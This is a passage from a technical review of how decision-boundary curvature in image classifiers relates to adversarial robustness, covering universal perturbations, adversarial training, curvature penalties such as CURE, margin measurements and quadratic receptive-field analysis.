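This result may need only modest curvature. If the length of random noise has to be about 55 times the margin, the vectors from the curved subspace were about 11 times the margin. The parabola formula then gives a κr of about 0.017.

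They also drew random vectors of the same length from a subspace built from the normals, but these did not reach such high rates. In the projection tests of Jetley and colleagues, slope did about as well as curvature. For universal perturbations, however, curvature seems to add something beyond slope, at least in LeNet.

The perturbations that the earlier algorithm produced also support this. The algorithm does not explicitly use curvature, yet the decision boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet bend strongly towards the images in cross-sections along its perturbations, and are much flatter in cross-sections along random directions.

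The theorem also helps explain why universal perturbations are so varied. Two random vectors from the curved subspace were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.1. Training a network to resist a few of these perturbations leaves many others that still fool it, which fits the earlier finding that such retraining helps little.

These experiments support the mechanism but do not test the size of the bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that the average curvature in the subspace was positive, whereas the theorem needs a minimum curvature for most directions. They also did not put a measured κ into the formula and compare the result with the length actually needed. They could not have used their curvatures for this, because they had not divided them by the gradient's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2018) published the result at a conference the following year as *Robustness of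 Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*.

### Distances measured in many directions

Widths can also be measured without a curvature formula, by moving an image until its label changes. Paiton and colleagues did this in 2026 by computing perpendicular perturbations for each image, starting with the shortest. The table shows how many of 100 images had a perturbation that reached the boundary of the normally trained ResNet-50 within a given distance. The study reports accuracies, which convert to whole numbers of images when divided by the network's overall accuracy of 95.25%.

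| Distance | First perturbation | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With ten classes, an image has nine rival classes, so flat boundaries would have at most nine different normals. Each perturbation in the search would lie in the space those normals span, so the search could find at most nine perpendicular perturbations. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, and even the fiftieth was hard to see. The limits on pixel values can tilt the perturbations slightly, but they are unlikely to account for the other 41. The boundaries must therefore bend or fold around the images.

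The curvature at the closest point may not explain these distances. If the margin is 0.1 and a perpendicular perturbation reaches the same boundary at 0.25, the parabola formula gives a curvature of about +3.2 in that direction. But Paiton and colleagues report that the mean curvature within these subspaces tends to be negative, and a boundary with negative curvature would bend away and leave the region open.

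Some of the perturbations may reach the boundary with a different rival class, or another fold of the same boundary. In both cases, the curvature at the closest point would give the wrong width. Paiton and colleagues had the data to compare the measured distances with those calculated from curvature, but they did not report the comparison.

They also searched for the boundary between the perpendicular directions, using a binary search along 100 random directions in each subspace. The average distance to the boundary grew less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few. In most of the cross-sections they drew, the distance changed smoothly from one direction to the next, but in some the boundary was much farther away in between.

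They conclude that the boundary stays close to the image throughout a large subspace. The slow growth in average distance is weak evidence, because a flat boundary would produce it too. In a subspace of k dimensions that contains the normal, a random direction reaches a flat boundary at roughly √k times the margin, or about seven times for k = 50. The averages also leave out boundary points with impossible pixel values. At least 40% of the directions remained for the normally trained network, but the missing ones probably include many of the longest distances. The existence of 50 short perpendicular perturbations is better evidence than the averages.

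Networks trained on handwritten digits have far fewer directions in which the boundary is close. Within a distance of 2, the first perturbation reached the boundary for 98% of the digits, but the fifth did so for only about 15%. For more than 95% of the 500 digits tested, the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular perturbations. Curvatures were also smaller and margins larger than for CIFAR-10, and by the formula both make a region wider. Pixel limits also contribute, because most pixels in a digit are already close to pure black or white, so many perturbations would push them out of range.

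### Connected but not convex

A region can be narrow around an image and still extend very far, so its width around one photograph is a poor guide to its overall size. If pixel values differ from their average by about 60 on a scale of 0 to 255, two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 18 apart when pixel values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, which is about 180 times a margin of 0.1.

Fawzi and colleagues explored this larger shape with their path search, which suggested that regions are connected but not convex. They ran the search on CaffeNet with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. The first used pairs of photographs, the second used pairs with altered noise, and the third paired photographs with images from other classes that they had perturbed to receive the same label.

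When the straight line between two images left the region, the algorithm moved the line's midpoint to the nearest point it could find inside the region, then repeated the procedure on each half. The search could confirm that two images were connected, but a failure would not have proved that they were separate.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex region with a smooth boundary has no negative curvature anywhere on that boundary. A region can be connected but not convex if another class's region bulges into it. The curvature is negative at the bulge, and a straight line between two points in the first region can pass through it.

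In the four-coordinate example, F equals 2 at both (0, 4, 3, 0) and (0, −4, 3, 0), so both points belong to the image's class. At their midpoint, (0, 0, 3, 0), F is −2, so the midpoint belongs to the rival class. But the two points are also joined by a path that lowers x₃ from 3 to 0, crosses from x₂ = 4 to x₂ = −4, and raises x₃ back to 3. This path stays in the image's class, because F never falls below 1 along it.

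The bulges seem to rarely block the straight path between two photographs, since most mixtures of two images along that path kept their label. This fits with the finding that only a small share of the difference between two photographs lies in the curved subspace, although Fawzi and colleagues measured that share on small CIFAR-10 networks and tested the mixtures on ImageNet networks.

### The same geometry in single neurons

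Vision scientists ask a similar question about single neurons, both real and simulated. They use the neuron's response to an image instead of the score difference, and they study equal-response surfaces instead of the decision boundary. Each surface contains all the images that produce a given response.

For a model neuron that adds up weighted pixel values, the surfaces of equal response are flat and perpendicular to the weight vector. Applying ReLU or an S-shaped function to the sum changes the spacing between the surfaces but does not bend them. The surfaces can curve when neurons in the same layer inhibit one another, or when a network has several layers.

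Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016), in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, link outward curvature, away from the origin, with greater selectivity, and inward curvature with greater tolerance. The width formulas lead to the same conclusion. If the surface of half the maximum response curves outward, it bends towards a strong stimulus that lies beyond it, so its curvature is positive and the set of images that produce at least half the maximum is narrow there. If the surface curves inward, the set stays open. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* gives the example of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that has inward-curving surfaces and responds to a vertical edge regardless of which side is light.

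How narrowly a neuron responds is separate from what it responds to best. In *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, Vilankar and Field (2017) call the drop in response around the best stimulus hyperselectivity. Curvature can also mislead researchers about what the best stimulus is. In *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*, Field and Vilankar simulated four times as many neurons as needed to represent an image and found that the usual measurements with spots or gratings missed the best stimulus by about 40 degrees in image space.

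Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe the drop in response and the curvature of the surface as "dependent on each other but not equal". The drop along a tangent direction depends on the second derivative of the response, and dividing that derivative by the length of the gradient gives the curvature, κ.

A unit that multiplies two filters makes the difference concrete. Grüning, Martinetz and Barth (2022), in *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision*, built such units into modern image classifiers. Leave aside the unit's normalisation and ReLU steps, and suppose that its filters have length 1 and are γ degrees apart. Let a be the image's component along the line halfway between the filters and b its component at a right angle to that line, in the filters' plane. The response is

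a² cos²(γ/2) − b² sin²(γ/2)

At b = 0, the second derivative of the response along b is −2 sin²(γ/2) for any a, while the curvature of the equal-response surface is tan²(γ/2)/a. Doubling the image's contrast doubles a and so halves the curvature, but the response falls off along b as before. Someone who measured only the surface's curvature would wrongly conclude that the unit had become less selective.

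In 2020, Paiton and colleagues measured both quantities in sparse coding networks, which represent an image with as few active neurons as possible. In these networks, neurons with similar weights inhibit one another. They tested 100 neurons on 600 two-dimensional slices of image space each, using 54 million inputs per network. In nearly all slices defined by the weights of pairs of neurons, the surfaces curved outward and the response fell off to the sides. The curvature increased with the number of neurons in the network.

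Linear neurons with identical weights were less selective than the sparse coding neurons. Out of 100,000 patches from natural images, more patches drove the linear neurons to at least half their maximum response, and those patches resembled the weights less closely. Since the weights were the same, the sparse coding neurons' greater selectivity must come from the interaction between neurons.

Networks with a sparse coding first layer were also harder to attack. In all but one comparison between two-layer networks, it took a larger average perturbation to make them assign 90% confidence to a wrong class. Grüning and colleagues also found that their multiplying units were less sensitive to attacks. These results seem to conflict with the theorem on universal perturbations, in which curvature makes a network easier to fool.

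The two results concern different surfaces, a neuron's response surface and the classifier's decision boundary. A neuron that responds only to a narrow set of images filters out many irrelevant patterns, which can protect the layers that depend on it. If a class region is narrow around a photograph, a small change to the photograph can alter its label. Paiton and colleagues did not measure how the neurons' curvature affected the decision boundary's curvature, so their results do not show whether one reduces the other.

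The two fields also differ on which direction counts as the feature. For a neuron with outward-curving surfaces, the feature is the best stimulus, which lies roughly along the normal, and the curved directions are departures from it. Jetley and colleagues treat the curved directions themselves as features. Suppose a network's label for photographs of deer changes from "deer" to "frog" whether one adds or subtracts a stripe pattern. The stripes then matter to both classes, as evidence for "frog" and against "deer". Along the stripe direction, the boundary has positive curvature when seen from the deer's side and negative curvature when seen from the frog's. Stripes of either contrast favor "frog", much as an edge of either contrast excites a complex cell.

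## Does curvature change with training as the reading predicts?

If the size of the curvature measured how heavily a network relies on a direction, a network with a much flatter boundary should classify far fewer photographs correctly. In 2018, Jetley and colleagues made the related prediction that any robustness gained by suppressing a network's response to its curved directions "must come at the cost of a corresponding loss of accuracy". Several training methods flatten decision boundaries, so their results can test both predictions.

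### Adversarial training

At every step, adversarial training perturbs the training images to increase the network's error as much as possible within a set limit, then adjusts the network to label the perturbed images correctly. In their 2026 study, Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the other on images with perturbations of length up to 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. They made the same comparison with two WideResNet-70 networks. They measured distances for 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class, and curvature for 50 of these.

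The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a flatter boundary both near the images and between pairs of test images, with more flattening near the images. Its boundary was also much farther from the images. The table shows how many of the 100 images were within a given distance of the boundary, measured by the shortest perturbation that reached it.

| Distance | Normal training | Adversarial training |
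|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 |

The typical margin rose from about 0.1 to about 0.8, while test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 90.83%, which nearly doubled the error rate.

The larger margin accounts for part of the flattening, because it lowers the limit on positive curvature at the closest boundary point from about 10 to about 1.25. If a region became eight times as wide without changing shape, all its curvatures would fall to an eighth. Multiplying curvature by margin would correct for this change in scale, but Paiton and colleagues do not report that product.

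Other results suggest that adversarial training did more than enlarge the network's regions. It increased the variety of rival classes near the images for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet-70. The perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also looked more meaningful. For example, they added wheel-like shapes to pictures of ships that it mistook for cars. The network may therefore rely on different patterns after adversarial training, a change that a comparison of overall curvature cannot reveal.

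The two ResNet-50 networks differed less in curvature within random subspaces than within subspaces built from short perturbations. One would expect this if most directions are nearly flat in both networks, because a random subspace then contains little curvature for training to remove.

The training method mattered more than the architecture. Boundary distances were nearly the same in the two normally trained networks. They were larger in the adversarially trained WideResNet-70 than in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The evidence on curvature is more limited because the WideResNet-70 measurements cover only ten images. Paiton and colleagues also used only one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network, although five copies of each network for handwritten digits gave similar results.

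### Penalising curvature directly

Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, so isolating the effect of curvature takes a separate experiment. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tried to do this by adding a penalty on the curvature of the loss to ordinary training. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

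Training a ResNet-18 for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10 with DeepFool perturbations made its loss much less curved near the 100 test images where curvature was measured. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 also suggest that the loss became less curved. Before the extra training, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. A one-step attack uses a single gradient for the whole perturbation, so it can be nearly as effective as a 20-step attack only where the loss is close to linear.

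The penalty method, called CURE, starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries. Averaging over many vectors would be slow, and most directions have little curvature anyway, so CURE uses a single vector per image. It takes the sign of each entry of the loss gradient, scales the result to length one, and penalises

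‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss and h is the step length, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set to 1.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Training then minimises the loss plus a multiple of this penalty. Although the penalty acts along only one direction per image, the estimated sum over all directions also fell.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a 20-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 8. The adversarial training results come from an earlier study.

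| Network and test | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this by running the attack on the WideResNet for up to 100 steps, which left accuracy at 41.1%, and by trying an attack that uses no gradients, which left it at 44.5%. They concluded that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works.

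Their theorem explains why curvature should affect robustness. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the label changes, that its gradient has length g, and that its largest second derivative is ν. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the shortest perturbation has a length of at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

For g = c = 1, this distance is 1 when ν is close to zero and 0.5 when ν is 4. An attacker reaches the boundary sooner at the higher ν because the loss becomes steeper along the way.

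CURE reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. This is consistent with the loss that Jetley and colleagues predicted, but the penalty also affects slope, so the drop may not be due to curvature.

### The curvature of the loss and of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues note that the 2018 study used the Hessian of the loss, not that of the score difference. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), a study of how far image networks stay close to linear, also describes CURE as a penalty on the loss. With two classes, the relation between the two kinds of curvature is exact. The loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the score of the correct class minus that of its rival. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and H is the Hessian of F, then

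∇ℓ = −(1 − p)∇F

Hessian of ℓ = p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ − (1 − p)H

The first term of the loss Hessian depends on the slope of F and the second on its bending. A linear classifier has a flat boundary because H is zero, but its loss still curves along the normal by p(1 − p)‖∇F‖². If p is 0.99 and the gradient of F has length 10, this curvature is 0.99. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces it to 0.24 without moving the boundary.

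Projecting the loss's Hessian onto the tangent directions removes the slope term. Dividing the result by the length of the loss gradient then gives −PHP/‖∇F‖, which at a boundary point equals the curvature of the boundary. CURE skips both steps and measures curvature at the image instead of at the boundary. Its vector z also lies fairly close to the gradient, the direction in which the slope term is largest. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making its scores less steep, without making its boundary less curved.

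A measurement in the 2018 study helps separate the two effects. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction in which the loss curves most averaged 0.43 before training on DeepFool perturbations and 0.90 after. Two random directions would give about 0.02, and a linear classifier with two classes would give exactly 1. The increase suggests that the curvature of the scores themselves fell relative to the slope term, making the network more like a linear classifier.

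Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also drew cross-sections in which the boundary looked flatter after this training. The 2026 measurements on the boundary itself are better evidence about adversarial training, but for CURE, the 2018 study reports the curvature of the loss and not of the boundary.

### Low-curvature networks

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) defines normalised curvature as the size of the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian divided by the length of the loss gradient. Dividing by the gradient's length is meant to make curvature comparable between networks with steep and shallow gradients.

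To keep it low, they limited the curvature of each layer. In a chain of functions of one variable, the normalised curvature of the whole is at most the sum of the curvatures of its parts, each multiplied by the slopes of the parts before it. A similar limit holds for networks. Linear layers have no curvature of their own, so Srinivas and colleagues only restricted their slopes. They replaced ReLU with the smooth function

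(1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2)

which is close to ReLU when β is large and close to the straight line x/2 when β is near zero. The network learns its own values of β, and training penalises large ones.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 in seven ways. The last column gives accuracy after an attack of length 0.1.

| Training | Length of loss gradient | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
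|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

The combined method reduced normalised curvature by more than 90% but hardly changed accuracy. Flatter networks did not tend to be less accurate. CURE lowered accuracy the most, although five of the other methods reduced curvature more.

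The combined method also raised accuracy under attack by 26 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images, contrary to Jetley and colleagues' prediction. Their argument may still hold for a network modified after training to suppress certain directions, whereas a network trained with a penalty from the start can learn to use other features.

Low-curvature layers alone cut normalised curvature to about a quarter but barely improved robustness. The gradient penalty left more curvature but improved robustness far more. CURE produced the same average gradient length as the gradient penalty and almost the same robustness. In these networks, robustness was associated with small gradients, which casts doubt on the claim that CURE works mainly by reducing curvature.

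The fall in normalised curvature may also overstate how much the boundary flattened. Without the projection, the measure includes the slope term. For a linear classifier with two classes, the measure equals p‖∇F‖, so it can be large even though the boundary is flat. The normally trained network also had a β of 1,000, which turns each crease of a ReLU network into a very tight bend. Smoothing these bends would greatly reduce the second derivatives but might hardly affect the boundary's shape over a distance of 0.1. That would explain why the smooth activation function with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced curvature so much without improving robustness.

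The loss of accuracy seems to depend more on the size of the perturbations that a network is trained to resist. In the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training with perturbations of length 0.1 lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. With a length of 0.5, the reduction was 4.4 points for the ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues. In the CURE study, where changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8 out of 255 gives a length of 1.7, it was 15.5 points for a ResNet-18. This is only a rough pattern because the datasets and networks differ.

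### Later methods and the limits of flattening

Later work limits curvature in other ways. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a limit on curvature that holds for all possible images by adding up limits for the individual layers, and penalises this total during training. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a penalty that needs less computation, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. ELLE picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value expected if the loss were linear. If the loss is quadratic, the difference is proportional to its second derivative along the line. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along random directions, whereas CURE concentrates on directions near the gradient.

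*The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) reports on 35 networks trained to classify handwritten digits under seven strengths of a curvature penalty. Accuracy stayed at 97.8% (±0.3 points). λ, which combines second, third and fourth derivatives, stayed near −2.6 under moderate penalties. It fell to between −3.1 and −3.3 under the strongest, indicating a flatter function. This agrees with the CIFAR-100 results, although digits are much easier to classify than photographs.

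Flattening the boundary must eventually reduce accuracy, because a network without any curvature is a linear classifier. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) looked for the point where this happens in adversarially trained networks by varying how sharply the activation function bends. Accuracy under attack was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They attribute the decline below 4 to the network's reduced ability to represent complicated functions. Above 10, they found that the loss curved more sharply with respect to the weights, which is different from curvature with respect to the image. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already reported a benefit from gentler activation functions. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per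 setting and focused on accuracy under attack, so their results do not show how flat a boundary can become before ordinary accuracy falls.

Researchers can also penalise curvature only along directions they do not want a network to use. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) does this within a network's internal representation, to discourage the network from relying on misleading cues. The method also penalises slope along the same directions, so its success does not show that curvature matters separately.

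### More pieces but less bending

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones concluded that 13 robust CIFAR-10 networks had more complex boundaries than ordinary networks of the same designs. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces in a boundary, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that adversarial training flattens boundaries. A robust network's boundary could have more pieces and less curvature, just as a 100-sided polygon around a large circle has more sides than a small triangle but bends more gently.

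Kienitz and colleagues also inferred the number of boundary pieces instead of counting them. They moved training images to the nearest blend of images from another class and selected the 132 cases in which the move was unusually short. In the four pairs of networks with figures in the main text, the robust networks kept the original label for 79% to 94% of these blends, and the ordinary networks for 50% to 62%. Kienitz and colleagues argue that keeping the label requires extra pieces of boundary. Most of the blends were too blurred to show a recognisable object, so the result is little evidence about curvature near ordinary photographs.

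### Comparing networks and comparing directions

The results for low-curvature networks make it hard to treat the absolute size of curvature as a measure of reliance. A small example shows why the two can come apart. Suppose two networks have the score differences

F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₁²

F = 1 − 10x₃ − ¼x₁²

and that x₃ is almost exactly zero in every real picture. Both networks then change their answer at x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2, and deleting x₁ has practically the same effect on both. But at the boundary point straight along x₃ from the origin, the curvature along x₁ is 0.5 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. The second boundary is flatter only because the network responds ten times as strongly to x₃, a coordinate that hardly varies in real pictures.

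Without division by the gradient's length, both networks would have the same value here, but that value would depend on the scale of the scores and could also depend on the choice of images. Srinivas and colleagues found that the average length of the loss gradient differed more than tenfold between training and test images, while normalised curvature differed by only 2.5% in the normally trained network. Training settings may matter too, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that ordinary training dynamics can indirectly lower curvature in image space by limiting how sharply the loss curves as the weights change.

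These problems do not rule out comparing directions within a network. At any one boundary point, the gradient has the same length for every tangent direction, so dividing by it does not change how the directions rank by curvature. Jetley and colleagues described curvatures as "relative weightings", which would stay the same if a method halved every curvature. The evidence from flattened networks therefore counts against comparing the size of curvature between networks, but it does not test the ranking of directions within one.

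CURE could provide such a test because it penalizes loss curvature in directions near the gradient, where curvature tends to be high. Researchers could rank the boundary's curved directions before and after training with the penalty, then delete each direction from natural images and count how many of each network's answers change. If a direction dropped far down the ranking but deleting it still changed as many answers as before, the ranking would not reliably show which directions the network relies on. None of these studies reports this comparison.

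No one appears to have repeated the projection test, which keeps only an image's curved or flat components, on an adversarially trained network either. The nearest study is *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), which compared the adversarial perturbations of a normally trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The normally trained network's perturbations spread over a larger subspace. If accuracy depends on the same directions as the perturbations, the adversarially trained network should need fewer directions to classify projected images well. The study did not measure accuracy on projected images.

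## Do other measures pick out the same directions?

The groups that measured boundary curvature did not test their rankings on a network whose important directions they knew in advance. Researchers who use other measures have run such tests by planting a feature in the training data and checking whether the measure found it. Their results show which kinds of directions a curvature measure can find and which it must miss.

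### Distance to the boundary along a planted feature

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, generated 10,000 artificial examples with 100 coordinates each. One coordinate had a fixed value for one class and the opposite value for the other. The other 99 were random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They rotated the data at random so that the predictive feature did not line up with any single input, then trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, which classified new examples without error. They then measured the margins of 1,000 examples using a version of DeepFool confined to chosen directions.

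| Directions searched | Median margin | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The planted feature | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 |
| All 99 directions at right angles to it | 12.36 | 4.85 to 31.60 |
| Three random directions at right angles to it | 102.0 | 30.68 to 229.5 |
| Three random directions | 27.90 | 17.21 to 80.61 |

The boundary is close along the planted feature and much farther away in the other directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that the network had become approximately invariant to directions that do not predict the class. (Their formula puts the classes at +5 and −5, but a median margin of 2.50 suggests that they were only 5 apart.)

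The invariance is far from perfect. If the boundary were flat, margins of 2.50 and 12.36 would mean that its normal was tilted about 11 degrees from the feature. Some tilt is unavoidable because the noise in a finite set of examples is always slightly correlated with the class. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated this effect for a linear classifier trained in a single step. With these data, its margin over the 99 noise directions would be about 25 times its margin along the feature, compared with only about 5 times for the network.

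Curvature would fail this test, because the ideal boundary is flat and the planted feature is its normal.

A second artificial dataset had two features, either of which was enough to classify every example. The classes lay a small distance ε on either side of zero along the first feature and alternated every 10 units along the second. When ε was below 0.2, the network hardly used the first feature and divided the second into alternating slabs. When ε was above 0.5, it switched abruptly to using only the first feature. The switch could be detected only from the margins, because accuracy on new examples was 100% throughout.

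The slabs have flat, parallel faces, so their curvature is zero, even though the score difference must rise and fall repeatedly along the second feature. The switch also shows that training does not always produce the widest margin. The slab faces can lie 5 units from the examples, while a boundary that uses the first feature can be only about ε away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours connected regions, which would fit the results of Fawzi and colleagues' path searches.

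### Coarse and fine detail in photographs

Nobody knows in advance which directions predict the class of a photograph. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. In networks for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, margins were small along coarse patterns and large along fine ones. In a CIFAR-10 network, the margins were more even across patterns.

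To find out whether the data or the network's design caused this, they swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks. For digits and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the fine patterns, although the new profile did not exactly mirror the old one. Fawzi and colleagues attributed the resemblance between curved directions and edge filters to training, but they had no such control.

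For CIFAR-10, they also made a coarse version of each image by keeping only the coarsest quarter of the patterns. The table gives accuracy for three networks.

| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained on ordinary, tested on coarse | Trained on coarse, tested on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% |

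The middle column is a deletion test, and it shows that all three networks relied on fine detail. The last column shows that they didn't need to, since a DenseNet trained on coarse images lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary ones. Its margins along fine patterns also became very large. The margins therefore reflected what each network used, which can differ from what the task requires.

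A ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits without their coarsest patterns reached 98.71% accuracy on such images, so fine detail alone is enough to classify digits. Ordinarily trained networks have large margins along fine patterns, which suggests that they make little use of this detail, and an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached only 15.73% accuracy on the same images.

After adversarial training, margins grew most along fine patterns, although the perturbations used in training were mostly coarse. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had largely stopped using fine detail that the ordinary network relied on.

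Unlike curvature, a margin directly measures how large a change the network tolerates. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, says in a footnote that how easy an image is to attack depends on its distance from the boundary, not on the boundary's shape.

But the experimenter has to choose the directions first, and a poor choice can hide which ones the network relies on. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used random directions instead of cosine patterns, the differences in margin disappeared, because every random direction contains a little of each feature. Margins also have to be compared with how much real images vary along each direction. The linear classifier 2x₁ + 20x₂, for example, relied equally on two coordinates with very different margins.

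### Scores that are exactly quadratic

Most of the difficulties in measuring curvature arise because a network's Hessian changes from point to point. They disappear if the score difference is exactly quadratic:

F(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

Here H is the same at every image, so there is no need to choose a step length or average over images. If H has eigenvectors vᵢ of length one with eigenvalues μᵢ, then

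F(x) = c + fᵀx + ½ Σ μᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

This describes the whole computation. In the four-coordinate example, the quadratic part contains x₁ and x₂, and the linear part contains x₃.

The eigenvectors can also reveal something that the boundary's curvature does not. Suppose that F = x₁x₂, so that an image belongs to the class if two pixels are both lighter than average or both darker. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the sum and difference directions, a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. Therefore

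x₁x₂ = ½a² − ½b²

For the image (2, 1), this gives 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The boundary consists of the straight lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at their crossing, where it is undefined. Yet neither pixel alone gives any information about the class.

Projecting onto tangent directions makes a curvature measurement correct, but it removes this interaction. Jetley and colleagues' unprojected Hessian would keep it, but their result would also depend on how the network scales its scores.

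### Reading a quadratic unit

In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) developed a method for interpreting quadratic models of visual neurons and tried it on 50 units trained on 16-by-16-pixel views of natural scenes. Training favoured outputs that changed slowly as the view moved, turned or zoomed.

The method first finds the optimal stimulus, which is the input of a given length r that produces the largest output. Without a linear part, this is the first eigenvector, scaled to length r. With one, it is

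x = (λI − H)⁻¹f

where a computer adjusts λ, starting from the largest eigenvalue, until x has length r. The answer can depend heavily on r. For x₁² + x₂, the best input of length 0.5 lies along x₂, while the best input of length 10 is within three degrees of x₁. Berkes and Wiskott set r to the average length of the inputs.

Next, the method moves the optimal stimulus in various directions without changing its length, and finds the directions in which the output falls least, which Berkes and Wiskott call invariances. (Vision scientists call a steep fall hyperselectivity.) Without a linear part, the second derivative of the output towards vᵢ is μᵢ − μ₁, so the strongest invariances are the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to μ₁, the largest.

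One unit had leading eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54. Their eigenvectors were striped edge patterns a quarter of a cycle apart. Changing the stimulus from one pattern to the other preserved 99.6% of the unit's output. The unit therefore responded to an edge at a particular angle, whatever its exact position.

The second direction in a list of strongly curved directions may be a change that makes no difference once the first pattern is present, rather than a second feature. For this reason, Berkes and Wiskott recommend viewing only the first and last eigenvectors as pictures and applying the others to the optimal stimulus as transformations. One invariance looked unstructured on its own, but adding it to the preferred edge bent the edge into a curve.

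Another problem is that the same quadratic function can be written with different directions. For example,

4a² + b² = (√2a + b/√2)² + (√2a − b/√2)²

The left side uses the directions a and b, and the right side uses two directions 53 degrees apart. Both sides give the same output for every input. The eigenvectors are the only perpendicular choice (unless two eigenvalues are equal), but a network's features need not be perpendicular. The analysis is therefore more reliable for identifying the subspace a unit uses than for identifying the individual features within it.

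Berkes and Wiskott also used a better baseline than the curvature studies, which compared curved directions with random ones. They generated 50,000 random quadratic functions, scaled to match the trained units' mean and variance on the same inputs, and measured one invariance in each. Against this baseline, 28% of the trained units' invariances were statistically significant at the 95% level, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three significant invariances.

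They warn against ignoring the linear part without checking its size. The linear part was usually small in their own units, and the quadratic part was larger on average in all but four units. They cite measurements from the gerbil's ear in which both parts mattered.

### Bilinear image classifiers

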